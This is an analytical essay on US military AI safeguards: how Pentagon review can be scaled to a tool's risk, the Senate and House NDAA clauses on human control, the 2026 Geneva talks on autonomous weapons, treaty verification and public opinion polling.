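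There is some evidence that safeguards can speed adoption. ExecutiveGov reports GAO's warning that gaps in Responsible AI coordination and staffing could slow the fielding of AI. Six of the ten components in GAO's survey wanted more sharing of tools and good practice. That shows demand for help, but it doesn't show that projects with safeguards finish sooner.

The West Point aircraft experiment is more direct evidence about trust, since cadets followed the AI more readily when they were told it had been extensively tested. The researchers assigned that description at random, so it raised cadets' trust even though the advice was no better. A safeguard can therefore speed up adoption by reassuring users, even if it doesn't improve the AI's advice.

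The spread of GenAI.mil is some evidence against the 2022 plan's argument about trust. Most of the department's staff took it up in under a year without compulsory training, though leadership was pushing hard for its use. People evidently don't need much reassurance before they let a chatbot draft a memo. The trust argument is more plausible for software that aims a weapon, where people may need more reassurance. However, I know of no comparison of similar weapons with and without strong safeguards that would settle the question.

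### What follows if rivals don't hold back

Hegseth's June memo says that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year. It gives no source or breakdown, and a production figure cannot show how carefully those adversaries test their systems or who approves their strikes.

If he is right that no rival will restrain itself, American forces would need large numbers of cheap systems and defences that react within seconds. But a targeting tool that mistakes buses for missile launchers would still not help them, because it would waste missiles whatever the other side does. ARI adds that enemies will exploit fragile software with jamming, false data and deliberately misleading inputs. Competing therefore includes testing systems against a team that plays the enemy.

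Competition with rivals is a much stronger argument against restraints that reduce a system's effectiveness even when it works perfectly. If two drone swarms meet and only one has to wait for human approval, that one may lose. A government that still requires approval needs a reason other than effectiveness, such as the belief that someone should be accountable for a killing.

### When moving sooner is the safer choice

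Whether Hegseth's comparison of risks is right depends on a few numbers, which he doesn't give. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cell described earlier receives 200 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong. A new version of its tool is ready, and a full review would take ten weeks.

If the new version is better and makes 12 errors a day, waiting 70 days means 560 extra wrong recommendations. If it is worse and makes 40, fielding it immediately adds 20 errors a day until somebody notices. The weekly checks in the earlier monitoring example would take nearly three weeks on average to reveal the problem, which means about 380 extra errors. Assuming the review would have caught the fault, immediate fielding causes fewer errors on average unless the chance that the new version is worse exceeds about 60%.

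Without monitoring, the fault could run for all 70 days and add 1,400 errors. The threshold then falls to about 29%, or lower if the fault runs longer. So the case for moving quickly depends on good monitoring, and KJZZ's account of GAO's survey suggests that some projects may not have it.

The calculation also favours speed by counting all errors equally, although one error can kill a family and another waste a missile. It also assumes that the cell can go back to an older version that works, which a brand-new tool doesn't have. ARI warns that safeguards get harder to add once a tool is fielded, because programmes gain supporters and units come to depend on the tool.

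Similar reasoning applies to the wider purchasing reform of November 2025. The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Pentagon's Mission to Rebuild the 'Arsenal of Freedom'* describes the reform as accepting more risk in purchasing to reduce risk in operations, with an "85% solution" now and improvements later. That is a good trade if the missing 15% is battery life, but a bad one if it is the ability to recognise an ambulance.

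### Methods for keeping both

The simplest way to save time is to scale the review to the harm a tool could do. Officials would ask what happens if the tool is wrong and nobody notices, then set the tests and the seniority of the approver accordingly. Britain already makes more senior people responsible for more serious risks. A project team under a deadline will describe its tool as "decision support" in the hope of a lighter review, so somebody outside the team should set the level of review, based on where the tool's output goes.

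That level holds only while the use stays the same, so a change of purpose has to trigger a new review automatically. The platform can detect some changes itself, such as a connection to a new database, a new permission for an agent, or output that starts going into a target list. It cannot detect an officer copying a ranking by hand. Owners can also avoid a new review by writing the original purpose so broadly that nothing counts as a change. If every small edit triggers a review, reviewers will soon approve the changes without reading them.

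Policy sandboxes deal with rules that are unclear or contradict each other. The CDAO uses the term for an exercise in which officials from several agencies check a proposed use of AI against existing policy, looking for gaps in the rules, risks, and problems with safety or performance. (Elsewhere, it usually means an isolated place to run software.) A team with an agent that drafts strike plans could use the exercise to find out that nobody has decided whether the agent is part of a weapon system, well before the question delays fielding. However, officials working under the January strategy may treat any rule that gets in the way as the problem, and finding a gap achieves little unless someone is required to fill it. A sandbox also doesn't replace a trial, because a system can be used in line with every policy and still fail in conditions such as fog.

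Range trials before combat are harder to shorten. Project Agincourt plans to test systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat results are valuable because no range fully reproduces an enemy's jamming, but they are dangerous to collect and easy to misread. A strike on the wrong truck looks like a success until someone inspects the wreck. Testers should therefore confirm on the range that a system rarely picks the wrong target before using combat to learn whether it survives the enemy. Range results can still mislead if every trial uses the same crews and decoys.

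Approval in stages lets troops start limited use earlier. The tool might first run in the background, then recommend only vehicles in open desert, with a full check of each one, and later move closer to towns. The danger is moving to the next stage too soon. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of getting through 30 cases without an error, but practically no chance of getting through 300. Each stage needs a minimum number of cases as well as a date, and success in the desert should not by itself qualify the tool for use near towns.

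Reusing test evidence saves the most time when several organisations want the same product. The strategy calls for quick "reciprocity", under which one component accepts another's security approval. That works for network security, but the approval doesn't show how well a model recognises trucks. Accuracy results also transfer poorly from one place to another. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Russia or Germany. Every reusable result should list the model version, the conditions and the task, so the next user can see what it doesn't cover. The Pentagon may struggle to build a library of such results, since its officials told GAO that policy didn't require them to collect lessons from buying AI, including lessons about testing requirements.

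Emergencies will still call for waivers. A good waiver states which test was skipped, what extra precautions apply in the meantime, who will run the test later, and when permission ends. Waivers go wrong at renewal, because by then the unit relies on the tool and the person asked to withdraw it is in the middle of a war. Someone outside the unit should decide whether to renew, and should be required to review the results so far.

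### One model, three uses

Suppose the Pentagon buys a new language model that can also read images. One group uses it for travel forms and meeting minutes, another to predict which vehicle parts will run short, and a third to recommend targets. The table shows a possible review for each use, with invented times in working days.

| Check | Paperwork | Logistics | Target recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
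| Security test of the model, shared by all three | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Automated accuracy tests | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Background run beside the current planners | None | 10 | None |
| Range trials with crews and an opposing team | None | None | 20 |
| Legal review | None | None | 10 |
| Senior decision | None | None | 5 |
| Total before first use | 12 | 23 | 50 |

Paperwork tools need little more than the security test and a rule about what data people may enter, because users can read the result before they send it. For logistics, testers compare the model's predictions with the parts that actually broke last year. Planners then monitor the model for two weeks, and afterwards a person approves any order above a set price. The targeting cell waits ten weeks and then begins with limited use.

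If all three uses had the heaviest review, the paperwork users would wait 38 working days longer. Two million of them would each save ten minutes a week with the tool, so the delay would lose them about 2.5 million working hours in total, for almost no gain in safety. If all three had the lightest review, the targeting cell would start after 12 days, before any crew had tried the tool under pressure. Scaled review gives nearly all the users the speed they want, because very few of them work on targets.

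The first use easily meets the strategy's deadline of 30 days from public release. Logistics would miss it by a day or two, and targeting would take 70 calendar days. Reusing the test cases and most of the legal analysis might cut the time for targeting's next version to 30 working days, but that is six weeks, still over the limit. The targeting cell would do better to skip some versions and keep an older model whose error rate it knows, which means exempting it from Hegseth's 30-day rule.

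If an officer later wants to use the paperwork version to rank buildings by military importance, the platform should keep the ranking off the target list and send the request through the process in the third column. Of the 50 days, only the ten spent on security testing carry over.

In a war, the commander may ask to skip the range trials and get the tool after 30 days. An official could approve it for 60 days, only for vehicles in open desert, if two independent reviewers check every target and a date is set for the skipped trials. If the trials haven't taken place within the 60 days, the new version stops working and the cell returns to the old one.

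## Turning guardrails into binding rules

A dated waiver is useful only if the rule it waives stays in force. Most American safeguards for military AI are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. How firmly a safeguard binds depends on who can change it, how quickly they can do so, and who can enforce it.

| Form | Who can change it | How fast | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
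| Department memo, such as the Responsible AI tenets | The official who signed it, a successor or a superior | A day | Superiors in the department |
| Directive, such as 3000.09 | The secretary or deputy secretary | Usually months, but days if they insist | Superiors, with audits by the inspector general |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | A day | The White House, which can dismiss officials |
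| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber without the president | Often a year or more | Congress, through money and hearings; sometimes courts |
| Treaty | The member states together, though any of them can leave | Years to write, but often a year or less to leave | Other governments, and courts whose authority a state has accepted |

A rule's legal form has little to do with how strict it is. A memo requiring 15 minutes of review per target would be strict but easy to cancel, while a statute requiring "appropriate" judgment could last for decades without specifying how long a review must take.

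Statutes have mattered more since January 2026, because they are the only requirements that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive.

Congress enforces such laws mostly by limiting funds. One section of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, limits funds until the Pentagon reports on its software purchasing pathway and revises how it runs that pathway. Two other sections limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering. Courts are a weaker check, because American judges rarely review battlefield decisions, and a foreign family that lost its home to a mistaken strike would struggle to get a hearing. Presidents of both parties have also signed defence acts while declaring that some clauses intrude on their powers as commander in chief.

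### The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026

The framework that accompanied President Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI banned some uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

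For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps in writing.

The casualty rule was unusual because it covered software that only advises. Directive 3000.09 has no such rule and does not cover targeting tools, so the framework filled part of that gap.

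President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 put more weight on avoiding delay. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, quote its instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Both presidents wanted faster adoption and some human control, but they differed mainly on when that control applied. Under Biden's framework, an agency had to finish its tests and risk assessment before it relied on a high-impact system. An agency could meet Trump's standard of controllability by monitoring and correcting a system already in service.

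The June memorandum left the general rules for AI in national security systems to a new policy, due within 90 days. That policy will probably determine whether the 2024 bans survive. The next president could quickly replace either memorandum.

### The Senate committee's text, clause by clause

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 in June to approve its draft of the NDAA. The draft's text on AI and autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee also included large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

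The clause on human judgment would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The wording is similar to that of Directive 3000.09, which only requires designs that allow people to exercise judgment. Under the Senate wording, the Pentagon could be in breach if a crew approved everything at a glance, even if the weapon was well designed. The word "appropriate" is still undefined.

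Systems must also let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Kelly's bill defines this as the ability to understand the context in which a weapon is operating, to keep its use within the law and, "when appropriate given system design", to supervise, intervene in or end its use of force. Under that qualifier, a manufacturer could build a munition with no radio link and then argue that a stop button is inappropriate for it.

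The clauses on supervising and stopping a system have the same problem. The committee would require that operators can supervise a system and intervene or terminate its use of force, that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control, and that controllers receive adequate monitoring data. In Kelly's version, these duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the manual control is for occasions when an enemy has jammed or deceived the system. But an operator cannot take over a distant munition through a jammed link. Without the qualifiers, the clauses might rule out most autonomous munitions that fly beyond radio contact, but including them largely lets the Pentagon decide for itself what is practicable.

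Systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The data is easy to save, but a neural network that labels a truck as a launcher produces no list of reasons, so "logic" may mean the model's version and settings. Kelly's bill adds a record of what the human operators did, which matters at least as much.

The committee would write the directive's senior review into law and require the Pentagon's central test office to ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Kelly's bill would go further by requiring the office's director to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision, after an independent team had attacked it with jamming and false signals. The director would also have to retest the weapon after any significant software update and publish testing standards within 18 months.

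Congress would give this work to an office that has already lost half its staff and whose budget the Pentagon proposes to cut by two-thirds this year. The NDAA authorises spending, but the money comes from a separate appropriations act. If Congress assigns the duty without funding it, the office will have to delay weapons or certify them on thin evidence.

Kelly's bill would create an incident repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would cover cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. A separate clause would let operators raise concerns about a weapon's reliability "without fear of reprisal". Congress would receive classified briefings twice a year, so the public would probably learn little.

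The last safeguard is an absolute ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed something similar in 2023. The ban is clear, but it covers only the final step. AI could still process the radar and satellite data a president uses to judge whether an attack is under way, and propose targets for the response. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A president with a few minutes to decide would rely on somebody like Petrov, but the Senate clause does not require anyone to hold that job. Biden's framework covered this risk better because it required human involvement in the actions that inform the decision.

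### What the text permits

The committee's text would not ban any type of conventional autonomous weapon. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. Other parts of the bill would promote both by authorising a command for autonomous systems and setting up a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

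Kelly's amendment could well permit the hypothetical agent whose strike orders go to drones unless the commander objects within five minutes, provided the senior officials approved the arrangement. A person supervises the agent and can stop it, and the platform can log every step. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstate the amendment's effect when they write that it would block the removal of people from the "kill chain".

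Another clause requires systems to operate in line with international law, the rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy". The defense secretary can rewrite that policy, so this part of the statute would bind the department only to whatever its policy is at the time.

### The competing bills

The House bill contains less on human control. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for getting new models onto the Pentagon's platforms faster. The article mentions no counterpart to the Senate's clauses on judgment, supervision or nuclear launch. Both chambers want incident reporting, so it is probably the safeguard most likely to reach the final act.

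Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is stricter than the committee's text in several ways. It covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, where the directive's definition uses "and" instead of "or". Under the bill, a weapon system that only identifies targets by itself might therefore count as autonomous. The bill applies to weapon systems, so it might not cover a stand-alone tool on an analyst's screen.

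Schiff's bill would forbid an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link from engaging any target a person had not already selected. This would stop the hypothetical loitering munition from hunting for tanks when its link is jammed, which is when a commander would most want it to. The bill would also require AI in weapons to follow the 2020 ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so that later revisions to the principles could not weaken the requirement.

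The bill's accountability rule is less well designed. A "designated commander" would answer for every engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For a platform as widely used as Maven, that officer could be a four-star general who never sees an individual target.

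Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting, which would close part of the gap in the committee's nuclear clause. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced another bill. The Arms Control Association finds the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, but this cannot be true of Kelly's, which has no surveillance clause. The committee therefore left domestic surveillance, one of the two issues behind the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, largely unresolved.

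### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its version on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports it as 219 to 206. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the chamber had still not taken up the bill by mid-November. Democrats opposed beginning debate because of the military action against Iran and the size of the budget, so disputes unrelated to AI are holding up their own AI safeguards. Kelly himself voted against the committee's bill because of its cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

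As of 17 November, staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig lists the autonomous systems command and limits on contractors' share buybacks among the unresolved differences. It doesn't list the AI safeguards, which could mean that the negotiators agree on them or that nobody has made them a priority. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Congress does not appear to have agreed a final text by early December.

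If Congress doesn't enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. Democrats then take control of both chambers, and Reed, who co-wrote the original AI text, is in line to chair the Senate committee. A lapse would delay the safeguards but might strengthen them. Democrats would still lack the votes to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By mid-November they had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 in the Senate.

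### The talks in Geneva

An American statute cannot restrain Russia or China. Governments have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, to seek rules that could restrain those countries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

Since 2023 the convention's expert group has had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Its 2025 drafts described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. They called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it, such as limiting what types of target a weapon may engage, how long it may operate and over what area. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, which suggests that the dispute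 is now more about whether to make good practice compulsory than about what it is.

The parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

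The meeting ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status, which may include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the group may now write an instrument instead of a list of elements, but the states that opposed a binding one in November can oppose it again in 2028.

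In October, a larger majority, 163 states, backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but no single state can veto them. Supporters could therefore write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

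### Declarations and summits

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. It launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. These states commit to reviewing the legality of new systems, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, training operators, testing systems throughout their lives, and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that states have endorsed since November 2023 does not. Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed human control over nuclear decisions outside the declaration in November 2024.

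A declaration like this is quick to write and can include states that would refuse a treaty. Officials who want a safeguard at home can cite it to their own ministries. But this one has no inspections or penalties, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

Support for voluntary rules has shrunk at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. The Pentagon loosened its own rules the same year.

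### The case for a treaty, and the objections

The best argument for a treaty is that it restrains both rivals, so neither has to drop human approval for fear that the other will. A treaty could also outlast a change of president. Under the 1980 convention, a state that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting is over.

Rules are also easier to agree on early, because governments give up weapons more readily before their forces depend on them. In 1995 the convention's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. According to AP, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread.

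The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. It would ban a drone that searches a town for men with rifles, but allow a ship's autonomous missile defences within limits. This answers the common objection that a ban would leave troops defenceless. The treaty would still need to specify how many unforeseen errors make a weapon "unpredictable", because every system that learns from data makes some.

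Opponents reply that the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon carries them out. They add that autonomous weapons may prove more accurate than frightened soldiers, and that a treaty would mainly bind governments that keep their promises. The 2025 decisions by Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to leave the landmine treaty support the last point, because those countries feared Russia, which had never joined.

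However, existing law leaves a gap because it governs attacks but barely specifies how much a person must know before delegating one to a machine. A treaty could set a minimum for that knowledge even if some powers stayed out, because their allies and suppliers might apply it. It would do much less to stop Russia from using autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

### Why software is hard to verify

Suppose a treaty bans drones that choose human targets by themselves. An inspector who opens one finds a camera, a processor and a radio, the same parts as in a drone that an operator controls throughout. The difference is in the software, which a technician can replace in minutes after the inspector leaves.

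Access to the software would help only a little, and checking it would be much harder than counting missile silos from a satellite. Governments would be reluctant to show it, since an enemy who knew how a detector works could learn to fool it. Inspectors also cannot tell how a neural network will behave from its stored numbers, so they would have to test it on many cases. Even then, the state could keep another version elsewhere.

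Several methods could partly verify compliance. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software and check drones against it on later surprise visits. This would show whether a drone's software had changed without revealing the code, but it would miss drones the inspectors never saw. A treaty could also limit things that are harder to hide, such as how long a munition can search or how many drones one operator launches.

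States could also deposit hashes of their strike logs with a neutral body. If another state later challenged a strike, the accused government would show the full record to a few cleared inspectors, though it might refuse during a war. This method works better for a rule on using weapons than for a ban on owning them.

The difficulty of verification is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on certainty about compliance, but governments have accepted other treaties without verification. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and neither does most of the law of armed conflict. States rely on intelligence, investigation after the fact and the damage that exposure does to violators. That may be enough to deter routine use of a banned weapon, though probably not a secret stockpile for a major war.

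### What the public supports

A rule also needs enough political support to survive a change of government. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, and the researchers had registered their plan beforehand.

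Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three with lethal force and three without. In each set, one AI advised a person, one acted with a human in the loop, and one acted autonomously. Support was consistently higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries.

People who saw AI in general as beneficial were much more likely to support its military use. This was the strongest predictor of support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was linked mainly to opposition to fully autonomous killing, and had little to do with views of other uses. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, and suggest that some respondents regard it as dangerous but necessary. In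 Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

A law or treaty against fully autonomous killing would therefore have public sympathy in all nine countries, including China, although public opinion has less influence on policy there. Public pressure for rules on target-recommendation software seems less likely, because respondents did not distinguish sharply between most uses short of autonomous killing. This makes it harder to regulate such tools, which armed forces already use on a large scale. Views may have changed since the survey, which Ipsos conducted a month before the strike on the school in Minab.
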